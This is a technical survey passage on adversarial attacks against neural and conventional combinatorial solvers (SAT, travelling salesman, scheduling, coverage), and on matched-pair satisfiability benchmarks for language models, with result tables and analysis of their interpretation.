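The original cities stay where they are because moving one would amount to deleting it and adding it elsewhere, and Archetti and colleagues proved that finding the shortest tour after a deletion is also NP-hard. Joining the deleted city's two neighbours can leave a tour 1.5 times as long as the shortest. In the first counterexample, the shortest tour of the five points is R–Z–S–M–D, and deleting Z leaves R–S–M–D, which is 11% longer than the shortest tour of the remaining four.

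### Results for DTSP

DTSP is a neural network that predicts whether a map has a tour no longer than a target length. Geisler and colleagues attacked it on maps of 20 to 40 cities, the range Prates and colleagues had trained it on. They set the targets 2% above or below the length of the shortest tour.

When an added point lengthens the shortest tour, the attack has to raise the target length to keep the answer the same. For the square, a target of 4.08 is 2% above the shortest tour. Adding (0.5, 0.4) raises the shortest length to 4.28, so the attack has to raise the target to 4.37 to keep it 2% above.

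When a tour within the target existed, the attack made DTSP answer no in most cases. Prates and colleagues had measured 80% accuracy at the same 2% margin on new random maps, so that score greatly overstated how well the network handles maps with a few extra cities.

NeuroSAT was already biased towards answering "unsatisfiable", and its errors on satisfiable formulas were in that direction. DTSP was biased towards answering "yes" in Prates and colleagues' tests, so this attack had to work against the network's bias.

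A conventional heuristic could have answered these questions by finding a tour within the target. *Improving Generalization of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based TSP Solvers* (2021) describes one such program, LKH, which starts from a tour and improves it by exchanging a few edges at a time. Its tours are nearly optimal, so a margin of 2% would usually be more than enough.

One possible cause is the square-root relationship between the number of random cities and the length of their shortest tour, which Prates and colleagues suspected of influencing DTSP. The shortest tour of 25 random cities is about 12% longer than that of 20, but adding points close to an existing tour lengthens it much less. If a network relied on the usual increase, the target length would be too short by its estimate and it would answer no, as DTSP did. If this is the cause, cities placed at random within the permitted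 region should also lower accuracy somewhat, and a random baseline can measure by how much.

### Results for ConvTSP

Geisler and colleagues attacked ConvTSP, which outputs a tour, on maps of 20 cities. After the attack, the optimality gap was above 2%, compared with the 0.60% that Joshi and colleagues had reported for the same decoding method on ordinary maps of that size.

For comparison, a simple heuristic called farthest insertion has a gap of 2.3% on unaltered maps. It builds a tour from a single starting city. At each step it picks the city whose nearest neighbour on the tour is farthest away, and inserts it where it adds the least length. It requires no training and never reorders the cities already on the tour.

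The attack removes most of the advantage that ConvTSP gained from a million solved maps. This doesn't show that farthest insertion would do better on the attacked maps, because the 2.3% figure comes from unaltered ones. The added cities might make the maps harder or easier for the heuristic too. Running it on them would have settled this and taken little compute.

A gap of 2% is also a mild failure compared with NeuroSAT's. The network still returns a valid, near-optimal tour that many users would accept. The gap may be small partly because the attack maximised the cross-entropy instead of the gap.

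The change in size also complicates the comparison. Adding five cities to a map of 20 makes it 25% larger, and this ConvTSP was trained only on maps of 20, so some of the increase in the gap could come from the number of cities rather than their positions. The same five cities enlarge DTSP's maps by 12.5% to 25%, but most of the enlarged maps are still within the range of sizes used to train it.

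As a control, a random baseline adds five cities at random places that pass the insertion test. Its maps therefore have the same number of cities as the attacked maps and the same guarantee about the optimal tour. The added cities tend to lie near the tour in both sets of maps because the test requires it. If the network does worse on the attacked maps than on the baseline maps, the cause must be the particular positions the attack chose.

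The baseline cannot separate the effect of size from that of the insertion test, because its maps differ from the training maps in both. Ordinary random maps of 25 cities would show the effect of size alone. The remaining difference would come from the unusual clustering of permitted cities along the tour, and training on more varied point distributions might reduce that difference.

### Other ways to build maps with known shortest tours

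The insertion rule can also build a map of any size, together with its shortest tour, starting from three cities. Three cities have only one tour, and every pair is an edge of it, so any fourth city passes the test. One can then add more cities one at a time, discarding any that fail. The process can always continue because a city placed exactly on the tour always passes.

Cheapest insertion finds the shortest tour of any map built this way if it adds the cities in the right order. That order is a short certificate that the tour is optimal, so by Yehuda and colleagues' argument, the rule cannot build every map unless NP = coNP. Geisler and colleagues start from maps that a solver has labelled, so they can include maps that the rule could not have built from three cities.

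Operations researchers wanted instances with known shortest tours long before anyone attacked a neural network, mainly to test heuristics. *A new benchmark set for Traveling salesman problem and Hamiltonian cycle problem* (2018) points out that for many instances in the existing benchmark collections, nobody knows whether the best tour found so far is optimal. If a heuristic found the shortest tour of such an instance, nobody might be able to tell.

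That benchmark takes its instances from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether one can follow the links of a network through every node exactly once and return to the start. One can turn such a network into a travelling salesman instance by setting the distance between two nodes to 1 if they are linked and 2 if they are not. If a network of n nodes has a Hamiltonian cycle, its shortest tour has length exactly n, so a person who builds a network knowing that it has such a cycle also knows the length of the shortest tour in advance. *A new benchmark set for Traveling salesman problem and Hamiltonian cycle problem* also considers translating other NP-complete problems into networks of this kind. Such a translation could turn a formula with a planted satisfying assignment into a travelling salesman instance with a known answer.

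Papadimitriou and Steiglitz (1978), in *Some Examples of Difficult Traveling Salesman Problems*, design instances to trap heuristics that improve a tour a few edges at a time. For any whole number k, they construct an instance with 8k cities and exactly one shortest tour, whose length is 8k. There are 2^(k−1) × (k−1)! next-best tours, and the designer can make them as long as desired. None of them can be improved by changing fewer than 3k edges. With k = 5, for example, the instance has 40 cities and 384 next-best tours, and a heuristic must change at least 15 edges at once to improve any of them.

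Another method uses facts that are true of every tour. *Partial polyhedral description and generation of discrete optimization problems with known optima* calls it the random cut concept and gives the details for symmetric travelling salesman instances. For example, every tour crosses the boundary around any group of cities at least twice, because it has to enter the group and leave it. Suppose a shortest tour crosses the boundary of a group exactly twice. Adding an amount t to every distance between a city inside the group and a city outside it makes this tour longer by 2t and every other tour longer by at least 2t, so this tour is still a shortest one.

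One could start with all distances equal, so that every tour is a shortest tour, then pick a tour and repeat this step with many different groups. The groups and amounts together prove that the tour is optimal. Solvers such as Concorde look for facts of this type to rule out shorter tours. The random cut method was meant to produce instances that come with both a known solution for testing heuristics and the form of the constraints that a solver needs to prove that solution optimal.

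These older instances would be awkward tests for the networks above. Those of Papadimitriou and Steiglitz include arbitrarily large distances between some cities, and those from Hamiltonian cycles have only two different distances, so in general neither kind can be drawn as points on a map. ConvTSP needs coordinates, so it could not take them as input. DTSP could, because it takes a list of distances, but an error would show only that it fails on instances very unlike its training data. Adding five cities to an ordinary random map gives a test much closer to that data.

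A few constructions do consist of points in the plane. *Hard to Solve Instances of the Euclidean Traveling Salesman Problem* presents a family of them and proves geometrically what the shortest tour is for each instance. On one with 200 cities, Concorde took more than a million times as long as it does on standard benchmark instances of similar size. Because the proof already gives the shortest tour, a researcher could score a network such as ConvTSP on these instances even where labelling them with a solver would be impractical.

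## Attacks when the best solution is unknown

Geisler and colleagues' attack on travelling salesman networks must start from a known shortest tour, and it can add a city only where the new shortest tour is easy to work out. Lu and colleagues avoid both restrictions with an attack that does not require the best solution and relies only on a guarantee that its edits cannot make the optimum worse.

### The no-worse-optimum rule

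Let s(Q) be the cost of the solver's answer to an instance Q, and c\*(Q) the lowest possible cost. The attacker changes Q into Q̃.

1. The permitted edits guarantee that c\*(Q̃) ≤ c\*(Q).
2. The attacker runs the solver on both instances and finds that s(Q̃) > s(Q).
3. It follows that s(Q̃) − c\*(Q̃) ≥ s(Q̃) − c\*(Q) > s(Q) − c\*(Q).

Because the solver's cost has risen and the optimum has not, the solver's excess cost has grown by at least s(Q̃) − s(Q), which the attacker can measure. If the length of a solver's tour rises from 105 to 108, the excess has grown by at least 3, whatever the length of the shortest tour. The optimality gap grows for the same reason. For problems that maximise a value, the edits must not lower the best value, and the attack succeeds if the solver's value falls.

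Lu and colleagues' edits meet an even stronger condition, that every old solution remains valid and is no worse than before. After a successful attack, the solver's old answer would therefore be better than its new one.

The test can miss failures. Suppose an attack shortens the solver's tour from 105 to 104 and the shortest possible tour from 100 to 90. The gap between them grows from 5% to almost 16%, but the attack does not count as successful, because the solver's tour got shorter.

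### The permitted edits

In the asymmetric travelling salesman problem, the distance from A to B may differ from the distance from B to A. The attacker halves a distance that the solver's current tour doesn't use, since halving one it does use would shorten that tour. Halving a distance can't make the shortest possible tour longer.

A map of four cities shows how a shorter road can mislead a solver. The distances are the same in both directions at first:

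| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| B | | 2 | 4 |
| C | | | 2.5 |

The nearest-neighbour heuristic always goes to the closest unvisited city. Starting from A, it takes the route A–B–C–D–A, a shortest tour, with length 9.5. If the attacker halves the distance from A to C, the heuristic goes to C first, then to B, and has to take the long road from B to D. Its tour now has length 10.5, although the old tour still has length 9.5.

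In the scheduling problem, jobs share a data centre's limited computing capacity, and some can't start until others finish. The aim is to minimise the makespan, the time when the last job ends. The attacker removes dependencies between jobs. Every schedule that was valid before is still valid, but a simple scheduling rule may start a newly available job too early and use up capacity that a more urgent job needs.

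The maximum coverage problem is to choose up to k sets from a list so that the elements they cover have the largest total weight. The attacker adds elements to sets that the solver did not choose. Any selection of sets then covers at least as much as before.

### Attacking a solver through its answers

Most conventional solvers make discrete choices, such as which two edges of a tour to exchange, so they have no useful gradients and the gradient attacks in the previous sections do not work on them. Lu and colleagues' attackers need only the objective value of the solver's answer, so they can treat any solver as a black box.

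Lu and colleagues' most effective attacker is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. It receives the instance as a graph and selects an edge to alter by choosing one end and then the other. The solver then runs on the altered instance, and the attacker is rewarded according to how much worse the solver's solution becomes. It can make up to 20 edits to a map or schedule and up to 10 to a coverage problem. They trained it on 50 instances of each size and tested it on 10 or 20 others.

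They compared it with a random baseline and with simpler searches, including one that tries many random sequences of edits and keeps the most harmful.

### Tours and schedules

MatNet, a neural solver from the group behind POMO, takes a matrix of distances as input. Lu and colleagues attacked MatNet and three conventional heuristics. The table gives average tour lengths on 100-city maps, in millions.

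| Solver | Original maps | Random edits | Trained attacker | Increase under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 2.1456 | 2.1423 | 2.2533 | 5.0% |
| Furthest insertion | 1.9209 | 1.9188 | 2.0144 | 4.9% |
| MatNet | 1.6545 | 1.6492 | 1.6873 | 2.0% |
| LKH3 | 1.5763 | 1.5716 | 1.5862 | 0.6% |

Twenty edits change only about 0.2% of the 9,900 distances on such a map. Random edits made the tours slightly shorter on average, as expected when some roads get shorter, so the increases under attack come from the choice of edits. Even without a trained attacker, keeping the worst of 130 random sequences raised MatNet's average to 1.6772, an increase about two thirds as large as the trained attacker's.

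LKH3 found tours averaging 1.5763 on the original maps, and the edits cannot lengthen those tours. MatNet's average tour length on the edited maps is therefore at least 7.0% above the optimal average, compared with at least 5.0% on the original maps.

MatNet was more sensitive than LKH3 but less sensitive than the two simple heuristics, nearest neighbour and furthest insertion, which lost more than twice as much as MatNet. The attacker chose different edits for each solver, so the table compares each solver's performance on its own worst maps. Still, the heuristics' larger losses suggest that fragility is not peculiar to neural networks.

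MatNet may also have been at a disadvantage because some altered maps were of a type it never saw in training. The original maps satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that a direct trip is never longer than a detour. Halving one distance can break this rule, because a detour along the shortened road may become shorter than the direct trip. Random edits can break the rule in the same way but did little harm, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

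The amount of training data made little difference. A version of MatNet trained on a fixed set of 10,000 maps, instead of new maps at every step, went from 1.6556 to 1.6919, a 2.2% increase.

The scheduling results involve no neural solvers, and some of the losses are much larger. On 50-job instances, a heuristic called Tetris, which packs jobs by their duration and resource needs, produced an average makespan of 0.8227 (in units of 100,000). The trained attacker increased this by 14%, to 0.9397, and even random removals increased it by 4%. Lu and colleagues call Tetris the most robust of their three heuristics at this size because its schedules were still the shortest after the attack, but its makespan rose by the largest percentage. A rule that always runs the shortest job first had an increase of only 1.4%, though its schedules were longer than those of Tetris before the attack.

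### Solvers that run out of time

For maximum coverage, Lu and colleagues also attacked three general-purpose solvers, the commercial Gurobi and the open-source SCIP and CBC. All three use branch and bound. They divide the possible solutions into smaller and smaller groups, and discard a group once they prove that it contains nothing better than the best solution found so far. If they run to the end, they prove their answer optimal, within a small numerical tolerance. Here the solvers had half a second for instances with 100 sets and 200 elements. The table gives the average weight covered, in units of 10,000.

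| Solver | Original instances | Random edits | Trained attacker | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 0.7491 | 0.7495 | 0.7409 | 1.1% |
| Greedy | 0.7349 | 0.7353 | 0.7239 | 1.5% |
| SCIP | 0.7115 | 0.7116 | 0.6788 | 4.6% |
| CBC | 0.7184 | 0.7020 | 0.5029 | 30.0% |

The greedy method repeatedly chooses the set that adds the most uncovered weight. It always covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible weight, so no attack can push it below that. It also beat SCIP and CBC on the original instances, so half a second was too short for those solvers even without an attack.

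On some altered instances, CBC found no valid solution in time, even though choosing no sets is a valid solution. This suggests that CBC had barely begun its search. If these instances counted as zeros in the average, six such failures among the 20 test instances would be enough to produce the whole 30% loss.

Gurobi lost only about 1% here. The paper's best-known claim, that Gurobi's performance can fall by over 20%, comes from a harder problem in the appendix, maximum coverage with separate constraints. Each element is black or white, and the solver has to choose sets that cover as much black weight as possible and no more than a fixed number of white elements. The attacker adds black elements to sets that the solver did not choose.

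With 30 sets and a one-second limit, Gurobi's average fell from 18.8934 to 14.2740, a loss of 24%. On two larger sizes, with limits of two and five seconds, it lost about 12%. Each size had ten test instances, and Lu and colleagues again mention cases in which the solver found no valid solution in time. If those cases were scored as zero, two or three of them among the ten instances would account for the entire 24%.

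Even before the attack, Gurobi did worse than a greedy method on the two larger sizes. The formulation may be partly responsible, because it multiplies variables together where simple linear inequalities would do. When Lu and colleagues removed the time limit, Gurobi took much longer on the attacked instances than on the originals. The abstract of *ROCO*, the version accepted at a machine learning conference, repeats the 20% claim, with the condition that it applies "under the given time limit".

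A branch-and-bound solver that stops early can report its best solution so far, with a bound on how much better any solution could be. The user then knows that the answer may not be optimal and can let the solver continue. NeuroSAT might also find some of the solutions it misses if it ran for more rounds, but when time runs out it answers "unsatisfiable" where "unknown" would be correct. LKH3, the greedy methods and MatNet return a valid solution but do not indicate how far it is from the best one.

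### How much of the damage is chance

A branch-and-bound solver's running time can vary widely even when the problem stays the same. In *When Solvers Get Moody*, Adegbindin, Dietrich and colleagues (2026) ran SCIP 100 times on each of 1,009 benchmark problems, changing only the random seed and the order of the variables and constraints, so every version had the same solutions. On one problem, most runs finished in well under a minute, but 11 of the 100 hit the four-hour limit. On another, listed as unsolved at the time, two of the 100 runs found a solution and proved it optimal. One took about two minutes and the other almost three hours.

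These are extreme cases, and many of the problems had stable running times. The instability often comes from ties, where the solver rates several choices equally and picks one based on a trivial detail. Different picks can lead to completely different searches. NeuroSAT does not have this weakness because its output does not depend on names or order.

Chance may therefore explain part of the losses that Lu and colleagues measured. On their largest separate-coverage instances, random edits raised Gurobi's average by 7%, while the greedy method's average hardly moved. Probably the best possible value also changed little, and Gurobi happened to find better solutions within its five seconds. An attacker that runs such a solver hundreds of times and keeps the worst result will find a drop even if its edits have no systematic effect. As a control, one could run the solver equally often on the original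 instance, with different seeds, and again keep the worst result.

The longer running times without a time limit could still result from an unlucky search, because Gurobi normally repeats the same search when given the same input and seed.

There is better evidence that conventional solvers can be slowed down deliberately. Singla, Pareek and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback*, trained language models to write optimisation problems that are difficult for the solver SCIP. The reward depended mainly on how many groups of solutions SCIP had to examine. Problems that were invalid or had no finite optimum earned no reward, and a separate term discouraged the models from simply writing larger problems.

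For two types of problem, the problems generated by a 12-billion-parameter model required 1.7 to 5 times as much median search effort from SCIP after the model was trained. They were also harder than the untrained model's problems for Gurobi and HiGHS, which were not used in training, and chance variation in SCIP's search would not explain that. By contrast, the clause and literal edits that misled NeuroSAT on unsatisfiable formulas made those formulas easier for conventional solvers.

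Singla and colleagues write each problem from scratch, so their results do not show how much a small edit can affect a solver. They also measure the solver's effort rather than wrong answers. Conventional solvers can clearly be made to run slowly, and heuristics such as nearest neighbour can be made to give poor answers. None of these experiments made a complete solver give a wrong answer after it had finished its search.

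### Moving cities to widen the gap

Lu and colleagues' rule does not require knowing the optimum, but it still restricts the edits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Solve Travelling Salesman Problem with Hardness-Adaptive Curriculum*, let the attacker move every city on a map, with no limit on the total distance moved. They wanted to produce difficult maps for training, and they needed a measure of difficulty that did not require solving each map.

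They compare the network M with a slightly improved copy of itself, M′, which they get by training M for a few more steps. If the two networks' tours of a map X have lengths C_M(X) and C_M′(X), the hardness of the map is

H(X, M) = (C_M(X) − C_M′(X)) / C_M′(X).

The copy's tour cannot be shorter than the shortest tour, so H cannot exceed the true optimality gap. For example, if the network's tour has length 5.5, the copy's has length 5.2 and the shortest has length 5.0, then H is 5.8% and the true gap is 10%. A high H therefore proves that the network does badly on that map, but a low H does not prove that it does well, because both networks may share the same weakness.

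The generator starts with random cities and moves them by gradient ascent on H. After each step, it rescales each axis separately so that the cities fill the unit square again. It treats the copy's tour length as a constant when computing the gradient, so each step moves the cities in a direction that should lengthen the network's tours, whether or not the shortest tour gets longer too.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 50-city maps with a network trained on uniformly random cities, and used Gurobi to find the shortest tours:

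| Maps | Network's tour | Shortest tour | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 5.80 | 5.70 | 1.70% |
| After gradient ascent | 4.86 | 4.35 | 12.36% |

After the cities were moved, the network's tours got shorter, but the shortest possible tours shrank by much more. Lu and colleagues' test would have counted this as a failed attack, because under that test an attack succeeds only if the solver's answer gets worse. The larger drop in the optimum is known because Gurobi computed the shortest tour for each altered map. Neither the gradient steps nor the rescaling guarantees anything about how the optimum changes. The hardness formula gives a lower bound on the gap between the network's tour and the optimum for one map at a time.

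The gap depended strongly on the gradient step size. The results above used a step size of 5, and increasing it to 10 raised the gap to 14.7%. With step sizes of 0.1 and 0.5, the gaps were 0.7% and 1.5%, both lower than on the uniformly random maps. Either small steps made the maps slightly easier or the two sets of measurements are not fully comparable.

A much simpler generator, which uses no information about the network, produced a larger gap than the attack. It scatters the cities around three to seven random centres and rescales the map to the unit square. When the centres were far apart compared with the spread of each cluster, a network trained on uniform maps had an average gap of 20%. The attack's 12% is therefore only weak evidence that it targets a special flaw in the network, since maps with ordinary clusters can be even harder for such a network.

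The method was more influential as a source of training data. *Generative Modeling for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning on the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2025) credits it with the best previous results on difficult distributions. Zhou and colleagues used the same attacker to test POMO on 100-city maps and to study defences.

### Problems with several objectives

Liu and colleagues extend this kind of attack to problems with competing objectives. When a tour should be both short and cheap, usually no single tour is best, so a solver returns a set of tours with different trade-offs. The three networks they attacked, EMNH, PMOCO and CNH, all build on POMO. Each takes a preference, such as 30% weight on distance and 70% on cost, and looks for the best tour under that weighting. Running the network with many different preferences produces the set.

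The attack treats each preference as a separate problem. It starts from uniformly random instances and takes three gradient steps to increase a version of the network's training loss, rescaling the input after each step. For two objectives, Liu and colleagues attacked 100 instances for each of 101 preferences, or 10,100 in total. Taking more than three steps did not widen the gap, which suggests that the loss is only a rough substitute for it.

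They score a set of solutions by its hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area covered by all outcomes that are no better than some solution in the set, up to a fixed reference point. A larger area is better. The gap is the percentage by which the network's hypervolume falls short of a conventional method's. The table shows the gaps before and after the attack for problems of size 100.

| Problem | EMNH | PMOCO | CNH |
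|---|---|---|---|
| Tours with two objectives | 2.15% → 2.33% | 3.34% → 3.23% | 1.64% → 2.12% |
| Delivery routes | 4.11% → 4.32% | 4.19% → 4.21% | 0.62% → 3.99% |
| Packing (knapsack) | −3.47% → 6.59% | −3.22% → 7.09% | −3.93% → 6.00% |

The attack had little effect on tours, although Liu and colleagues describe its effect as strong and consistent across all problems and sizes. PMOCO's gap fell slightly. The hypervolumes they report for CNH imply a gap of about 3% after the attack instead of 2.12%, but that is still a modest increase. For EMNH on these tours, Lu and colleagues' attacker produced a gap of 2.53%, larger than the one the new attack produced. The new attack had a larger effect on delivery routes with 50 customers, where EMNH's gap rose from 2.93% to 4.73%, and its largest effect was on packing.

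The packing figures are hard to interpret because all three networks beat the conventional method on the original instances. That method solves a series of weighted problems and can miss good trade-offs even if it solves each one exactly. CNH had the highest hypervolume on those instances, 0.8608, and PMOCO's was 0.7% lower. After the attack, PMOCO's hypervolume was 7.1% below the conventional method's. Measured against the best known solutions each time, PMOCO's shortfall therefore grew by about six percentage points, not the ten one would infer from the table.

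Both shortfalls are lower bounds, because the best possible set of solutions may be better than any these methods found. A positive gap on an attacked instance proves that the network's solutions are not the best possible. But the change in the gap does not prove that the attack made the network worse, because the conventional method could have been further from the optimum on the original instances than on the attacked ones. This seems unlikely to explain all of the change for packing, where the change is large.

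The conventional method's hypervolume on the packing problems fell from 0.8283 to 0.6483. Liu and colleagues interpret such declines as evidence that the attack also harms conventional solvers, but the attack changes the items to be packed, and the new items may allow only worse trade-offs. Without a guarantee like Lu and colleagues' that the best possible score cannot fall, a lower score does not show that a solver has done worse.

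## Small edits that change the answer, and tests of language models

A network can fail on an edited formula in two ways. It may change its answer when the correct answer has stayed the same, which is a sensitivity error, or keep its answer when the correct answer has changed, which is an invariance error. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) draw this distinction for image classifiers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

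They found that protecting a network against sensitivity errors can make invariance errors worse. Some of their classifiers came with a proof that no change to an image below a certain size would alter the output. They found changes below that size that made people put the image in a different class, so the proof guaranteed that the classifier would misclassify the changed image.

Geisler and colleagues' attacks on NeuroSAT keep the correct answer fixed, so they can detect only sensitivity errors.

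### One literal can change the answer

The two kinds of edit can look very similar. For example, the last clause of the four-clause contradiction from the introduction is (not a or not b), and each edit below changes one literal in that clause.

| Edit | New last clause | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "not b" | (not a) | Still unsatisfiable |
| Negate "not b" | (not a or b) | Satisfiable, with a and b true |
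| Add c | (not a or not b or c) | Satisfiable, with a, b and c true |

A correct solver must keep its answer after the deletion and change it after either of the other edits. The size of an edit does not indicate whether the answer should change.

The same is true of larger formulas. In the unsatisfiable half of a NeuroSAT training pair, some assignment satisfies every clause except the last. If any variable missing from the last clause is added to it, in whichever form that assignment makes true, the formula becomes satisfiable. With 40 variables and about four literals in the last clause, at least about 36 different single-literal additions change the answer.

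Geisler and colleagues brought NeuroSAT's accuracy on satisfiable formulas below 50% with about two edits per formula. Each of NeuroSAT's training pairs has one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable formula, and two edits can also turn one into the other, by deleting a literal and adding its negation. A network whose output never changed within two edits would therefore get one formula in every such pair wrong.

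### What the training pairs leave out

Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on these pairs to rule out crude shortcuts. A network that gives both instances in a pair the same answer is always wrong about one of them, so training on pairs penalises invariance errors directly.

Training NeuroSAT on paired formulas does not similarly discourage sensitivity errors, in which the network changes its answer after an edit that leaves the correct answer unchanged. Each training formula comes with a close neighbour that has the opposite answer, but not with one that has the same answer. The network could therefore learn that single literals are important without learning which ones are important in a given formula. This would fit the results of the attacks, but only a comparison with a network trained on unpaired formulas could show whether the pairs made NeuroSAT more fragile, less fragile or neither.

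### Scoring both halves of a pair

Matched pairs can also serve as a test. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, gave language models pairs of 3-SAT formulas that differ by one edit, and counted a pair as correct only if the model was right about both formulas. They call the resulting score the accurate differentiation rate (ADR). For M pairs it is

ADR = (1/M) × (A₁B₁ + A₂B₂ + … + A_M B_M),

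where Aᵢ is 1 if the model is right about the satisfiable formula in pair i and 0 if it is wrong, and Bᵢ is the same for the unsatisfiable formula.

Let r_S be the share of satisfiable formulas that the model gets right, and r_U the share of unsatisfiable ones. Then

max(0, r_S + r_U − 1) ≤ ADR ≤ min(r_S, r_U) ≤ accuracy = (r_S + r_U)/2.

The upper bound holds because a pair counts as correct only if both answers are right. The lower bound is reached when the errors are spread over as many pairs as possible. If a model is wrong about 20% of the satisfiable formulas and 30% of the unsatisfiable ones, it can fail at most half of the pairs.

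A program that always answers "satisfiable" has an accuracy of 0.5 and a pair score of 0. A model that is right about every satisfiable formula and 60% of the unsatisfiable ones has an accuracy of 0.8 and a pair score of 0.6.

The bounds also give a range for NeuroSAT's pair score, which nobody reported at the time. NeuroSAT classified 73% of the satisfiable formulas and 96% of the unsatisfiable ones correctly, so if the test set contained both halves of each pair, its pair score was between 0.69 and 0.73.

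Low pair scores need careful interpretation because part of the drop from accuracy to pair score is arithmetic. If errors on the two halves are independent, the pair score is r_S × r_U, so a fair coin has an accuracy of 0.5 but a pair score of 0.25. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on pairs made from graph colouring problems, and contrast its accuracy of 0.77 with its pair score of 0.60. Their other figures imply that it was right on about 76% of one class and about 79% of the other, and independent errors at those rates would also give 0.60. In that test, the pair score added no information beyond the two separate rates. It is most useful when a model strongly favours one answer, because it exposes a bias that accuracy can hide.

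### Language models on matched pairs

A bias like this led Zhang and colleagues to use pairs. They first gave 12 language models random 3-SAT formulas with 75 variables and asked each model to work step by step and report whether the formula was satisfiable. Most models were nearly always right at 3.5 clauses per variable, where almost all formulas are satisfiable. At 5 or more, where almost none are, most models' accuracy fell towards zero because they kept answering "satisfiable". GPT-5 and o1, two OpenAI models trained to reason at length before answering, did much better.

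To build the pairs, they generated random formulas with 3.5 to 4 clauses per variable and kept only the unsatisfiable ones. Most large random formulas at that density are satisfiable, so a model that relied on the number of clauses would tend to misclassify these. To make each satisfiable partner, they tried negating a literal in a random clause, then replacing a literal with one on a different variable, then deleting a clause. They stopped when the solver MiniSat found the edited formula satisfiable.

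A solver therefore produced both labels in each pair, so the edits are sound but not efficient. An efficient rule would have to specify in advance which edit restores satisfiability.

The test used 70 pairs for each number of variables. GPT-5 scored 0.79 at 25 variables. Models not trained in long reasoning typically scored below 0.2 at 25 or more variables, which is worse than random guessing and reflects their bias towards one answer.

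At 50 variables, GPT-5's score fell to 0.35, but only about 20% of its runs finished before the time limit. The score must exclude unfinished runs, since otherwise it could not exceed about 0.20. It is therefore based on few pairs, which are probably not typical because harder formulas may take longer. The low completion rate is clearer evidence of difficulty than the score.

NeuroSAT's score of about 0.7 at 40 variables is not directly comparable, because the model was tested on formulas from a different generator and had trained on a great many pairs of exactly that kind.

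Zhang and colleagues also translated the 3-SAT pairs into vertex cover, the problem of deciding whether some set of k nodes in a graph touches every link. The translation preserves the answer, but at 25 variables GPT-5's pair score dropped from 0.79 to about 0.27. The standard translation turns a 25-variable formula of this density into a graph with more than 300 nodes, so the longer input may explain much of the drop.

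On matched pairs of 2-SAT formulas, which have at most two literals per clause, GPT-5 kept a high score up to 50 variables, the largest size tested. Claude Opus 4 got almost no pairs right beyond ten variables.

### Building a contradiction from implications

2-SAT has a fast algorithm, so the general hardness of SAT cannot explain errors on it. Its structure also makes it easy to build formulas with a known answer and adjustable difficulty. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, February 2026) presents a set of tests built this way.

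A clause with two literals is the same as an "if … then" statement. The clause (not a or b) is true unless a is true and b is false, so it means "if a, then b". To build an unsatisfiable formula, one writes a chain of such implications that leads from a variable to its negation and back again:

a → b → not a → c → a

Each arrow becomes one clause:

| Implication | Clause |
|---|---|
| a → b | (not a or b) |
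| b → not a | (not b or not a) |
| not a → c | (a or c) |
| c → a | (not c or a) |

If a is true, the first two arrows make it false, and if a is false, the last two make it true, so no assignment can satisfy all four clauses. A 2-SAT formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the arrows for its clauses contain a cycle like this one, through a variable and its negation.

The cycle can be any length, and deleting any clause breaks the chain and makes the formula satisfiable. In the example, negating the a in the last clause also makes the formula satisfiable, because setting a false and c true then satisfies every clause. These cycles could therefore supply matched pairs without a solver, although Es-sebbani and colleagues did not use them that way.

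The researchers tested seven models whose weights are public. For each number of clauses, they generated ten cycles and described each in six fixed wordings, such as rules about which guests attend a party. The correct answer was always "unsatisfiable". The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Clauses | Qwen3-Next-80B | GPT-OSS-120B | OLMo-3 32B | Phi-4-reasoning | Llama 3.3 70B |
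|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100.0 | 91.7 | 98.3 | 83.3 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 98.3 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 83.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 96.7 | 93.3 | 88.3 | 41.7 | 18.3 |
| 50 | 81.7 | 56.7 | 65.0 | 3.3 | 11.7 |
| 100 | 76.7 | 40.0 | 51.7 | 0.0 | 20.0 |

The models had to answer in text, without running a program. Outputs that hit the length limit counted as errors. This affected Phi-4-reasoning, which had 15% of its outputs cut off across the whole benchmark. None of GPT-OSS-120B's outputs were cut off, so the length limit did not cause its fall from 91.7% to 40%.

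### Right answers without solutions

Es-sebbani and colleagues also built three kinds of satisfiable formula, each with a solution that is easy to find if one sees how the formula works.

- Tied variables: a few variables are free, and every other variable must equal one of them or its opposite. Any choice for the free variables gives a solution.
- Forced variables: pairs of clauses such as (x or y) and (x or not y) fix some variables. In the remaining clauses, either all literals are positive or all are negative, so one value for all the remaining variables satisfies them.
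- Bridged groups: one group of variables appears only in positive clauses and another only in negative clauses, apart from a single clause that links the groups.

The models had to give an assignment whenever they answered "satisfiable". The table compares the percentage of correct decisions with the percentage of valid assignments at the largest size tested for each kind.

| Kind | Clauses | Qwen3-Next-80B: decision | Valid assignment | GPT-OSS-120B: decision | Valid assignment |
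|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied variables | 50 | 98.3 | 8.3 | 100.0 | 8.3 |
| Forced variables | 100 | 98.3 | 73.3 | 100.0 | 83.3 |
| Bridged groups | 200 | 93.3 | 16.7 | 73.3 | 23.3 |

On 50 clauses with tied variables, GPT-OSS-120B always judged satisfiability correctly, but more than 90% of its assignments violated at least one clause. It would have scored 100% on a test that checked only the yes/no answer. NeuroSAT, by contrast, had usually found a solution when it answered "satisfiable".

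Llama 3.3 70B is the extreme case, answering "satisfiable" to 88.3% of the unsatisfiable formulas. This explains both its scores near 100% on satisfiable formulas and its failure on even the shortest cycles.

### Clause order, filler and stories

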